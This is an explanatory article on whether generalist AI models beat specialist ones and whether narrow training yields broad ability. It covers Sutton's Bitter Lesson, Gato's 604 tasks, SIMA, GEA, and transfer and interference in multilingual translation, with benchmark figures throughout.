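# Generalist and specialist AI models, and whether narrow training produces general capability

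## Three meanings of "general": the method, the training data and the resulting ability

A generalist model is a single set of trained weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) that people use for many different kinds of tasks. Developers train or adapt a specialist model for a single field or task. The two are often alternatives for the same work. Researchers disagree about which does it better, and about whether training in one field can produce ability outside it.

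Health sensors give an example of each. A smartwatch shines light into the skin and records the pulse as a wave, and several neural networks can estimate heart rate or detect an irregular heartbeat from that wave. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares such networks. One is MOMENT, a generalist trained on measurements over time from many unrelated domains. Another is GPT-PPG, a specialist trained on more than 100 million pulse segments recorded in hospitals. The specialists did best overall across 23 tests, but the generalists were competitive on several tasks, and older statistical methods beat both on some clinical estimates.

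### How a model gets its abilities

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next piece of a text or signal, or a missing piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an answer or a move, and the training procedure rewards outcomes such as a correct answer or a won game. Training from scratch starts from random weights instead of an earlier model's weights.

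Whether a model started from scratch matters for claims about narrow training, which is training whose data or rewards come from a single field. If a company fine-tunes a language model on mathematics alone and the model turns out to be good at law, its legal ability may have come from its broad pretraining, which a network trained from scratch on mathematics would not have had.

Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. A loss in performance is called negative transfer. Kataria and colleagues measured transfer by keeping a network's design fixed and training it on pulse data twice, once from random weights and once from the saved weights of a generalist. The generalist's weights gave a head start, which shrank as training went on. Oddly, MOMENT's weights gave about as large a head start as those of a second generalist, even though MOMENT's internal features,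 used without further training, were statistically no better on pulse tasks than those of a random network. Broad pretraining had made the network easier to train without giving it features that were directly useful for pulse tasks.

Capacity, or how much a network of a given size can represent, partly limits transfer because tasks that share a network also have to share its capacity. A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) helps show why this matters. A model's excess loss on a task is the gap between its prediction error and the lowest error possible. A generalist's excess loss on an even mixture of tasks is the average of its excess losses on the separate tasks, none of which can be negative. If the average is zero, each of them must be zero, so no specialist can do better on any task in the mixture. A specialist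 that ignores distinctions its own task doesn't require will also do worse than this generalist on tasks in the mixture that do require them. But a real network has limited capacity and training, so some excess loss remains, and the theorem does not determine which tasks it will affect.

### The Bitter Lesson

People who expect broad models to outperform specialist ones often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He means search, which works through large numbers of possibilities, and learning. Both keep improving as they get more computation. Sutton argues that writing human expertise about a problem into the program helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress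 then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who relied on search and learning instead.

Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge and more on calculation. In computer vision, early methods looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks use almost none of that.

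Sutton's reason is economic. Researchers tend to work as though their computation were fixed, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation becomes much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and it is still getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, though it barely improved until mid-2024 and then improved quickly. The computation used to train leading language models has grown faster, by about five times a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Cheaper chips can explain only part of that growth, and much of the rest presumably comes from larger budgets.

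The essay simplifies the history. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a reply to it, points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which drew on deep knowledge of chess. One feature, which concerned rooks behind pawns that could capture, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls this combination a hybrid. He also objects to the essay's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred and so offers little help to anyone choosing a method today. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview with Patel from September 2025, Sutton said the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

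Large language models may not illustrate the lesson. In the same interview, Sutton describes them as both a way of using massive computation and "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from what people have written. Rogers (2026) discusses that remark in a talk on what she calls the human knowledge loophole, and asks whether such models really succeed because they do without human knowledge.

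### From general methods to generalist models

Sutton's claim is about methods. Each of the four winners in his essay was a specialist built by a comparatively general method. The 1997 chess program, for example, only played chess, and the statistical speech recognisers only recognised speech. The four examples therefore cannot show that one model covering many fields would have done better than four separate ones.

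The word "general" can describe a method, the training data or the resulting ability. A general method is a training or search procedure that works on many problems with little change. Broad data come from many fields. General capability is the ability to do, or quickly learn, tasks in many fields outside those the model trained on. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero are the standard example of a general method used with narrow data. A model trained on broad data might still be weak outside the fields they cover, and narrow data might, at least in principle, produce wider ability than anyone intended.

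Patel put a version of this point to Sutton, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord. He said that MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and Atari video games, was a general framework for producing specialists, because each game needed its own training run. Sutton answered that "the idea is totally general" and that DeepMind had not set out to make one agent for all the games. That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open how well MuZero would have played chess if the same network had also had to learn Go and 57 Atari games. One can accept the whole of *The Bitter Lesson* and still prefer specialists, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that needing less knowledge about proteins is no reason to stop concentrating on proteins.

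Sutton also does not think that a general method automatically produces good transfer. Sutton told Patel that current deep learning has no reliable way to make training on one thing help with another, and that new training often damages what a network learned before. Where models do generalise well, Sutton credits the researchers who adjusted them until they did. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic sums to solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which looks very much like generalisation. Sutton replied that outsiders cannot tell what the models had already been trained on. The two agree that the ability exists but disagree about where it came from, and no test score can settle that.

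The label "general-purpose" can obscure the same difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to models that can perform a variety of tasks, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, and Evo 2, a model of DNA. It counts these two because people can adapt them to several jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to proteins. But both are specialists when judged by their training data, and all of those jobs lie within molecular biology.

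So the step from "general methods win" to "generalist models win" needs evidence of its own, and that evidence has to answer four separate questions:

- Does a generalist beat a specialist at the specialist's own task? A fair test of two finished systems can answer this, whatever the cause of the result.
- If the generalist wins, is the cause its breadth or its size? Broad models are often larger and have often used more computation. Size does not always help, however: in the pulse study the largest version of a model was the best choice in only about a third of cases.
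- Does narrow training give ability elsewhere? Here the tests have to lie outside the training field, and the model's starting weights have to be known.
- Do some narrow tasks demand broad knowledge? Predicting what a pedestrian will do next is one task, but doing it well may require knowing a good deal about people.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A matched comparison tests a generalist and a specialist with the same size, computation and relevant data, so that they differ only in breadth of training. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a comparison that was not matched. It describes a robot-control model trained on 100 tasks, and a model trained on only 12 of them did better on those 12. When the developers assembled a bank of such specialists and assigned one to each task, success across all 100 rose from 27.2% to 40.6%. They note that this gain combines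 the effect of specialisation with other causes, since they had also used earlier tests to choose each model's saved version and settings, and a bank of networks has more weights than one network. They leave a test of specialised designs with equal weights and computation to later work.

Training methods are hard to compare on equal terms, because matching them in one quantity can leave them unequal in another. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares continuing the pretraining of an existing language model with training one from scratch for software engineering. It makes the comparison twice, with equal amounts of text and then with equal computation. For the smallest models, the computation budget allowed more text, and the average shortfall from training from scratch fell from 2.1 percentage points to 0.15. For larger models, the same budget allowed less text, and the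 shortfall was 8.5 points instead of 5.7. A budget that counts only new training also leaves out the computation already spent on the existing model.

*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) comes closer to a matched design. Its models first train on a mixture of texts and then split into copies, each of which continues training on one domain. The paper compares this procedure, at equal training computation, with training the specialists from scratch and with splitting only for a brief final stretch. With models of 2.7 billion weights, 64 domains gave the best results. But using them requires storing 64 models and sending each query to the right one, which the training computation doesn't include, and the paper settles on 16 domains as the better compromise.

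Comparisons between models also depend on the strength of the baseline. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examined large pretrained models for genomics, satellite images and time series. In all three fields, it found that small, simple networks trained only on data from the target task could equal or beat the large ones. Beating a poorly tuned specialist is therefore weak evidence for a generalist, and a large specialist's results are weak evidence for it if nobody has tested it against a small one.

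Most published comparisons fall well short of these standards. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace architectures designed for data such as tables, graphs and molecules. Of the twelve comparisons the review relies on most, only four reported or controlled the computation each side used, and four gave the two sides different information. For example, one language-based system filled in missing facts in databases using written descriptions that its rivals did not receive. Among 43 studies that Rezaee rated for bias, 86% gave too little detail to judge whether budgets were equal, and 88% did not address contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. These are one person's ratings, and a study that does not report its budget may still be a fair test. The three best-rated studies were all re-analyses or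 experiments that removed part of a system to see whether it mattered.

Matched comparisons between generalists and specialists are rare partly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so hardly anyone can afford to train a specialist of the same size just to compare the two. Many developers also disclose little about their training data and methods, so outsiders cannot match them. A hospital or software firm can still use an unmatched test to find out which of two available products works better, but not why.

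Nor can it show whether the difference will last. Rezaee defines the gap as Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialized(N), where L is a model's error and N its scale. Many studies show that the generalist's error falls as models grow, but the specialist's may fall too, so the gap could close, hold steady or widen. Rezaee searched for studies that enlarged a language-based model and a suitable specialist together and tracked the gap between them, and found none. The nearest precedent Rezaee found, by Brehmer and colleagues, did this for two kinds of network that predict the motion of solid bodies, one with the symmetries of physical space built in and one without, so the experiment is at least feasible.

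## Gato: one network trained on 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, is one of the few generalists whose developers also trained a specialist of the same size. It is a single network of about 1.2 billion weights that plays Atari video games, captions images, chats, controls simulated bodies and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports 604 training tasks, which seem to be 596 control tasks, where the model chooses actions, and eight collections of text and images.

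### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of data, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Text already suits this format. For everything else, Reed and colleagues needed conversion rules:

- Text becomes a series of words and word fragments, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
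- An image becomes a grid of patches, 16 pixels on each side, in reading order. A small network turns each patch into a list of numbers that the transformer can use directly.
- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous value, such as a joint's angle or torque, goes into one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1. The bins have the numbers 32,000 to 33,023, so none of them shares a number with a piece of text.

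Sensor readings can fall far outside the range from −1 to 1, so a formula first compresses them: F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601), where sgn(x) is the sign of x. A reading of 1.0 becomes about 0.455, which falls in bin 744 and gets the number 32,744. The logarithm preserves finer distinctions between small readings than between large ones. Torques and other actions are already between −1 and 1, so they skip this step.

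A timestep is one round of observing and acting. Its tokens always come in the same order: text, image patches, other readings, a separator and the action. With k text tokens, m patches, n other readings and A action values per timestep, T timesteps take up T(k + m + n + 1 + A) tokens. The appendix gives the example of an image of 80 by 64 pixels, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 patches. A game with a screen of that size, no text and one button press per timestep would need 20 + 1 + 1 = 22 tokens per timestep, so 46 timesteps would fit into the 1,024 tokens that Gato can process at once. The robot arm has two cameras that each produce 64 patches, and its action has five parts, so each timestep needs 128 + 1 + 5 = 134 tokens before counting joint readings. At most seven of these timesteps fit, or about a third of a second of movement.

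During training, only some of Gato's predictions count. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, is

Loss = −Σ_b Σ_l mask(b, l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

Here s_l is token number l in sequence b, and p is the probability the network gave to that token. The mask is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to produce text and actions, but it isn't directly trained to predict its next observation.

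Two tasks can look identical on the screen but have different goals, so a quarter of the training sequences began with part of another episode of the same task. At test time, Gato likewise starts with part of a successful demonstration, which identifies the task. It then produces action tokens one at a time, and a program converts them into button presses or movements.

### Results, and where the training data came from

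Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale from 0, for random play, to 100, for the expert that Gato had learned to imitate. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. DM Lab, a set of first-person 3D levels, supplied 254 of the tasks and accounts for much of that count. Gato averaged 91 on DM Lab, where most levels are handcrafted and change little between episodes except in details such as wall colour and lighting. It also averaged 93 on BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, and 87 on Meta-World, a set of jobs for a simulated robot arm. It averaged only 31 on Atari games and 26 on simulated bodies that it had to control from images alone.

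On the real robot, Gato stacked blocks with shapes missing from its training data about as well as an earlier model trained only for stacking. On the hardest level of BabyAI, Gato scored 75, below two earlier systems that scored 77 and 90 after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations.

Most of the control data came from specialist agents. For each Atari game, the team trained a separate RL agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. For simulated walkers with different sets of limbs, they trained a separate agent for each body. They kept only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's level. Gato itself did no RL. It shows that one network can store hundreds of skills, but not that broad training can discover them, because narrow training had already discovered them. The experts' performance is also the top of the scale used to score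 Gato, and they still outperform it on Atari.

### The same network with only Atari to learn

Gato reached the level of an average human on 23 of the 51 standard Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size, 1.18 billion weights, on only those 51 games, and it did better than the average human on 44 of them. The experts that produced the training data fell short of human level on the other seven, so imitating them could have achieved little more.

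The result counts against the generalist at a fixed size, because Gato reached human level on 21 fewer Atari games than the specialist. If training on the other tasks had helped, or had done no harm, Gato should have played about as well. The most likely reason it didn't is that hundreds of other tasks competed for the same capacity.

The comparison may not have been entirely equal. The 51 standard Atari games made up 9.5% of Gato's training sequences, so a specialist trained for the same number of steps would have spent about ten times as many of them on those games. Reed and colleagues don't say how long the specialist trained. Even so, Gato trained on about 524 billion tokens in total, so at a 9.5% share it went through its 1.26 billion tokens of standard Atari play roughly 40 times.

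The Meta-World results are similar. A specialist with 79 million weights, a fifteenth of Gato's size, succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts across all 50 tasks. Gato averaged 87% of the expert score on 45 of them, even though it received the simulator's internal state as input and the specialist did not. The two measures differ slightly, but a small network was clearly enough for these tasks.

Reed and colleagues draw the more hopeful conclusion from the Atari result that a larger Gato might do better. They deliberately kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. The robot arm needs a new command every 0.05 seconds. On the robot's graphics card, Gato took about 0.01 seconds too long, even after the team had cut its context to a single step and made it produce all parts of an action at once.

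This explains why Gato was small, and there is some evidence that size would help. Among versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, the larger ones scored higher after the same amount of training data. But a larger Atari specialist might improve too, and the team did not scale up both to compare them. The robot's time limit also works against the generalist, because when hardware restricts a network's size, its developers have to choose what to use the capacity for.

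### Transfer to tasks held out of training

Gato's breadth could still be useful if it made new tasks easier to learn. To test this, the team removed all data for four tasks from the pretraining set and then fine-tuned models on between one and 1,000 episodes of each. They used the version with 364 million weights to save computation. They compared four starting points: pretraining on all the remaining data, on data from the same domain only, on text and images only, and no pretraining at all.

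The first task, cartpole, is to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. Pretraining on all the data gave the best results, followed by pretraining only on data from the same domain. Pretraining only on text and images gave no benefit over starting from random weights. Of the four tasks, this one gives the clearest support for broad training, because adding other kinds of control data improved on using data from the task's own domain alone.

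On assembly, a Meta-World task for a simulated robot arm, the model pretrained on all the data again did best, followed by the one pretrained only on data from the same domain. The gap between them was smaller than on cartpole, but it appeared with every amount of fine-tuning data. The model pretrained on text and images did worse than one trained from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. Neither cartpole nor assembly involves images, so what a network learns from captions has little obvious use in these tasks.

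In the DM Lab task, the agent must collect green apples and then a gold one. Pretraining on other DM Lab levels brought it close to the maximum reward, and adding the remaining data made no visible difference. Pretraining on text and images alone also helped this time. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's scenes look natural enough for knowledge from captioned photographs to transfer.

No form of pretraining helped with the Atari game boxing. The network that started with random weights seemed to do better than all the pretrained ones, including the one that had already learned other Atari games. The team attributes this to boxing looking very different from the rest of the data. Earlier research had also found transfer between Atari games difficult, because their visuals, controls and strategies vary so much.

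A test on the real robot gave a far larger effect. In all of Gato's robot data, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. They fine-tuned the full-size Gato on these demonstrations and some simulated examples, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A baseline trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. The baseline usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed a stable stack.

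The difference shows how much pretraining helped, but not how much of the help came from breadth, because Gato had already seen more than 15,000 episodes of the same arm stacking blocks and the baseline had seen none. In a further experiment in simulation, a model pretrained only on stacking data adapted to new block shapes better overall than one pretrained on all the data. For this skill, closely related data seem to have helped more than variety.

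Gato also showed little in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. In early tests on new environments, a demonstration in the prompt did not significantly improve its performance. This may be because its context was too short to hold more than a fragment of a demonstration. Gato could learn new tasks from fairly small amounts of data, but it had to be fine-tuned for each one.

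### Atari again, with more data

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) soon showed that generalists need not be weak at Atari. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, they trained one network with 200 million weights, about a sixth of Gato's size, on 41 Atari games. The middle half of its game scores averaged 126% of human level.

Multi-Game Decision Transformers used far more Atari data than Gato, almost 160 billion tokens against about 1.8 billion. The data came from agents at every stage of learning, so it included a lot of bad play. To learn from bad play without copying it, the network first predicts the return, the total reward still to come, and then predicts an action that fits that return. During play, a program shifts the first prediction towards high returns by adding 10 · (R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low) to the log-probability of each possible return R. It then picks a return that is both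 high and plausible, and the network predicts a matching action. In a number of games, the network's best episodes scored higher than the best ones in its training data.

Even so, Lee and colleagues found that "single-game specialists are still most performant". That comparison is less controlled than Gato's, because the specialists used different learning methods and a different kind of network than the generalist.

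Their transfer results were better than Gato's. They pretrained several kinds of model on the 41 games and fine-tuned them on five new ones, using 1% of the available data for each. Every pretrained model did better than one trained from scratch on the same 1%, including the pretrained model that used the same learning method as the one trained from scratch. This seems to conflict with Gato's boxing result. The difference may be due to their larger amount of Atari data or to the choice of games, since they tested five new games and Gato was tested on only one.

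### Agents built on multimodal language models

Many later agents start from a multimodal language model, already trained on large amounts of text and images, and then learn to act. General pretraining alone does not seem to be enough. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Without gameplay training, its underlying Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0%. After gameplay training, the agent came close to human players on the games it had practised, with about twice the success rate of its predecessor.

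Some of its ability carried over to games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in only two. The developers held Minecraft out of the gameplay data, but Gemini's training data presumably included a good deal about the game. The agent also beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points on ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024.

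After learning the new skill, the finished agent scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics competition, 20% lower on hard science questions and 8% lower on a coding test. *SIMA 2* calls these losses minor, but the first two seem larger than that. They occurred even though the developers had mixed data like Gemini's original training data with the gameplay to prevent forgetting. Specialising a generalist can thus cause negative transfer in the other direction, from the new task to the old abilities.

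Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, tried a wider range of tasks. Their agent, GEA, controls robot arms and phone apps, navigates buildings and plays games. It learned from 2.2 million recorded episodes and then practised in three kinds of environment with RL. Against published specialists the results were mixed:

| Tasks | GEA | Specialist |
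|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 94.7 | 84 |
| Procgen (video games) | 44.0 | 25 |
| LangR (household planning) | 50.0 | 51 |
| Maniskill (simulated robot arm) | 13.6 | 47.8 |
| Atari | 32.7 | 85 |

The Atari "specialist" here is the multi-game network of Lee and colleagues, which counts as a specialist because all its data came from Atari. GEA's average also overstates how well it played most games. It scored zero on 23 of 44 games, and three games supplied about two thirds of the total. RL training in other environments lowered its Atari average, which had been 40.3 before that stage. None of these comparisons can show what breadth contributed, because the systems differ in their starting models, data and training methods.

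The same problem affects ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025), an agent trained on more than 500 games. It completed 72% of one set of Minecraft tasks, against 42% for the strongest rival in its comparison. The developers also ran a more informative test, in which they varied their own agent's training data. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised its success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and records of other computer work raised it to 72%. The added data clearly helped, but each step also increased the total amount of training data, and *Game-TARS* has no version that received 200 billion more tokens of Minecraft instead. Where extra data from the target game don't exist, other games may be the only way to get more.

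### Generalists that won a matched comparison

The best evidence for a generalist comes from SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes how SIMA learned to follow short instructions in 3D environments by imitating human players. The developers also trained a separate agent with the same design for each of seven environments, using all the data they had for that environment. Every agent trained for 1.2 million steps except the specialist for Goat Simulator 3. The developers had little data for that game, so they picked the best version from several points in the specialist's training to avoid overfitting.

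SIMA beat the specialists by 67% on average, even though it had spent only part of its training on each environment. Its lead was statistically significant in all seven environments. The developers also trained agents that each skipped one environment, then tested each agent on the one it had skipped. The agent that had not trained on Goat Simulator 3 did about as well there as the specialist. The specialist was better at actions peculiar to the game, while the other agent was better at common skills such as walking to a place or picking out an object by its colour.

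This is close to the opposite of Gato's result on Atari. One plausible reason is that SIMA's environments have more in common, including a 3D view, keyboard and mouse controls, and instructions in plain English, so practice in one partly carries over to the others. The specialists may also have been weak for lack of data, since each learned from recordings of only one game. A different method might have produced stronger specialists from the same recordings. SIMA itself was far from expert. In one test on the space game No Man's Sky, it succeeded in 34% of tasks, compared with 60% for experienced human players.

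The GEA paper also reports a matched test using a smaller starting model, with half a billion weights. The test compared a generalist trained on all domains together with specialists trained on one domain each, using the same number of updates. The generalist did better on all five sets of tasks. The largest gain was on CALVIN, a set of jobs for a simulated robot arm, where the generalist succeeded 48% of the time and the specialist 35.5%. The other four gains were between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points.

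Those four differences are small enough to be partly luck. When Szot and colleagues repeated the generalist's training three times with different random starting conditions, it averaged 49.5% on an object-picking task, below the specialist's 54.5%. On CALVIN it averaged 43.8%, still well above the specialist. They also trained the model on pairs of domains and found that adding a second domain often lowered performance on object picking and BabyAI but greatly improved it on CALVIN and Procgen.

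The specialists in both matched tests also began with general pretraining. SIMA's used networks pretrained on images and video from the internet, and GEA's started from a full multimodal language model. Without that pretraining, GEA's small generalist dropped from 48% to zero on CALVIN and from 57% to 9% on object picking. These losses are much larger than any difference between training on one domain and training on several. The tests therefore show that a broadly pretrained model can gain from training on several domains, but not that a generalist beats specialists trained from scratch.

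The order of training may matter as well. *SEAgent* (2025) describes agents that learn to operate computer programs through RL. An agent that practised on all the programs at once did worse than specialists that had each practised on one. The developers then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' successful attempts, and continued training it with RL on several programs. This model did better than the specialists, though the comparison is not matched because it had extra training. As with Gato, narrow agents discovered the skills first, and one network then learned them all by imitation.

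## Many languages, media and robots in one network: how scale changes the effect of added tasks

Training on additional tasks made Gato worse at Atari games but made SIMA better at following instructions in 3D worlds. Researchers have measured both effects more closely in translation, in models that combine text with speech or images, and in robots, often at several network sizes. Added tasks tend to make small networks worse at tasks for which they already have plenty of data, but much of that loss disappears as the networks grow.

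### Why an added task can help or hurt

Tasks can help each other when they share structure. A network that translates both Spanish and Portuguese into English has to learn English only once, and much of what it learns about Spanish verbs also applies to Portuguese ones. Each language therefore provides extra training data for the other. The language with less data benefits most, because a large network can memorise a small dataset instead of learning general patterns from it.

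Tasks can also compete for a network's capacity. If Japanese and Finnish have little in common, the weights used for one are mostly unavailable for the other.

Tasks can also conflict during training. At each step, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, and uses it to adjust the weights. Two tasks can require opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose the Japanese examples alone would raise a weight by 0.3 and the Finnish ones alone would lower it by 0.2. The combined step raises it by 0.1, which slows progress on Japanese and makes Finnish slightly worse. A larger network eases the shortage of capacity and may also reduce these conflicts, since the two tasks can rely more on different weights.

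### One network for 103 languages

In an early large test of these effects, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues at Google trained one network to translate between English and 102 other languages (*Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, 2019). They used 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, with about 35,000 for the smallest language pair and 2 billion for the largest. For comparison, they trained a specialist for each of the 204 translation directions. Most specialists had about 375 million weights, close to the shared network's 400 million.

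The table gives average BLEU scores for translation out of English. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Languages, by amount of data | Specialists | Shared network, 400 million weights | Shared network, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 29.34 | 28.03 | 29.46 |
| Middle 52 | 17.50 | 16.91 | 17.67 |
| Bottom 25 | 11.72 | 12.75 | 12.52 |

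The shared network with 400 million weights translated rare languages better than the specialists did, but the others worse. Both effects were much larger for translation into English, where the average score rose from 21.63 to 26.96 for the 25 rarest languages and fell from 37.61 to 33.85 for the top 25. A network with 1.3 billion weights made up the losses in translation from English. But Arivazhagan and colleagues did not enlarge the specialists to match, so we can't tell from its scores whether sharing had stopped hurting performance. How the network was enlarged also mattered. A second version with 1.3 billion weights, which had wider layers but half as many of them, scored only 11.14 on the rarest languages when translating from English, below the specialists.

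To isolate the competition for capacity, the team also trained networks of the same size on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages and compared them on the ten languages common to all four. Scores fell as the number of languages grew, especially for languages with a lot of data.

The team could shift the losses from one group to another by changing how often each language appeared in training. They sampled a language that makes up a share p of the data in proportion to p^(1/T). (The paper prints the exponent as T, but only 1/T fits its description.) The largest language pair appears about 57,000 times as often as the smallest at T = 1, and about nine times as often at T = 5, the setting behind the table. At T = 1, translation from English scored 6.24 for the rarest languages and 28.63 for the top 25. With nearly equal sampling, the rarest rose to 12.87 and the top 25 dropped to 27.20. The smaller shared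 network did not match the specialists on the top 25 at any setting.

The direction of translation made a large difference. When the team trained a network only on translation into English, it scored 30.56 on the rarest languages, almost nine points above the specialists for those languages. A network trained only on translation out of English beat the specialists by little more than one point. Arivazhagan and colleagues explain that translation into English is one task with many kinds of input, so every language pair gives the network practice in writing English. Translation out of English is closer to a hundred separate tasks, and practice in writing Finnish does little to help the network write Zulu.

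The shared network could also translate between some pairs for which it had seen no examples, such as Belarusian to Russian. A specialist trained on one pair can't do this. Increasing the number of languages from 10 to 102 raised the Belarusian-to-Russian score from 36.28 to 50.26, but the French-to-Chinese score fell from 15.07 to 11.83.

### Multilingual systems overtake bilingual ones

Two years later, Tran, Bhosale and colleagues at Facebook (2021) tried to beat well-tuned specialists. *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* covers seven languages in both directions. The team gave the bilingual and multilingual models the same improvements, including extra training data that the team produced by machine translation.

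At an equal size of 480 million weights, the multilingual models scored slightly lower than the specialists, with 30.3 against 31.3 into English and 31.0 against 31.3 out of it. After fine-tuning on news articles, the two scored about the same. A multilingual model with 4.7 billion weights then reached 36.5 into English, compared with 34.2 for the small specialists. Out of English, the team's best multilingual model scored 33.3 and the specialists 32.1. The multilingual models led in all 14 directions, by 5.8 points for translation from Hausa, which had 1.7 million sentence pairs, but by one point for translation from German, which had 571 million.

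Unlike the Google team, Tran and colleagues also enlarged a specialist, though only for English to German. Before fine-tuning, its score rose from 39.8 to 40.3 as it grew from 480 million to 4.7 billion weights, while the multilingual model of the larger size scored 39.7. After fine-tuning, the large specialist scored 40.4 and the best multilingual model 40.8. These gaps are too small to mean much, since the paper lists the small fine-tuned specialist at 39.5 in one place and 40.4 in another. For a language with this much data, the two approaches are close to a tie when the specialist is enlarged too. The multilingual model's large gains were in languages whose specialists had too little text to learn from.

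*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that the harm from training one model on many languages depends on the model's size, the amount of data for a language pair and that pair's share of the training data. Enlarging the model to a standard size consistently reduced the harm and sometimes turned it into a benefit, so some of the earlier losses may have come from networks that were too small.

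### The cost of each added language

More recent work expresses the trade-off as a formula. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with language models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. These models predict text and do not specifically translate it. The formula for the loss in any one language is

L = L_∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens in that language. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second and third terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data, respectively. The researchers estimated the other constants from their runs.

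Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so each added language makes a network of a given size less adequate. They also found ψ = −0.04, so each added language slightly reduces the amount of text the others need. If the number of languages rises from 10 to 40 and nothing else changes, the second term grows by about 16% and the third shrinks by about 5%.

To keep the loss unchanged, the developers would need 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so it would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84. Training four separate models for ten languages each would take four times as much computation as training one, so sharing saves only about 4%. It saves far more text and storage, but each query to the shared model takes about 1.4 times as much computation as a query to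 one of the smaller models.

The formula describes an average language, sampled as often as the others, and does not account for the repetition of text that rare languages usually require. Pairs of languages differ a great deal in how much one helps or hurts the other. To measure this, the researchers trained models with 2 billion weights on an even mixture of two languages and counted the tokens needed to match a model trained on one of them. If the single-language model uses d tokens and the bilingual model needs s, the transfer score is (2d − s)/d. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. The researchers set d at 42 billion, so a bilingual model that matched the single-language model after 63 billion tokens would score 0.5.

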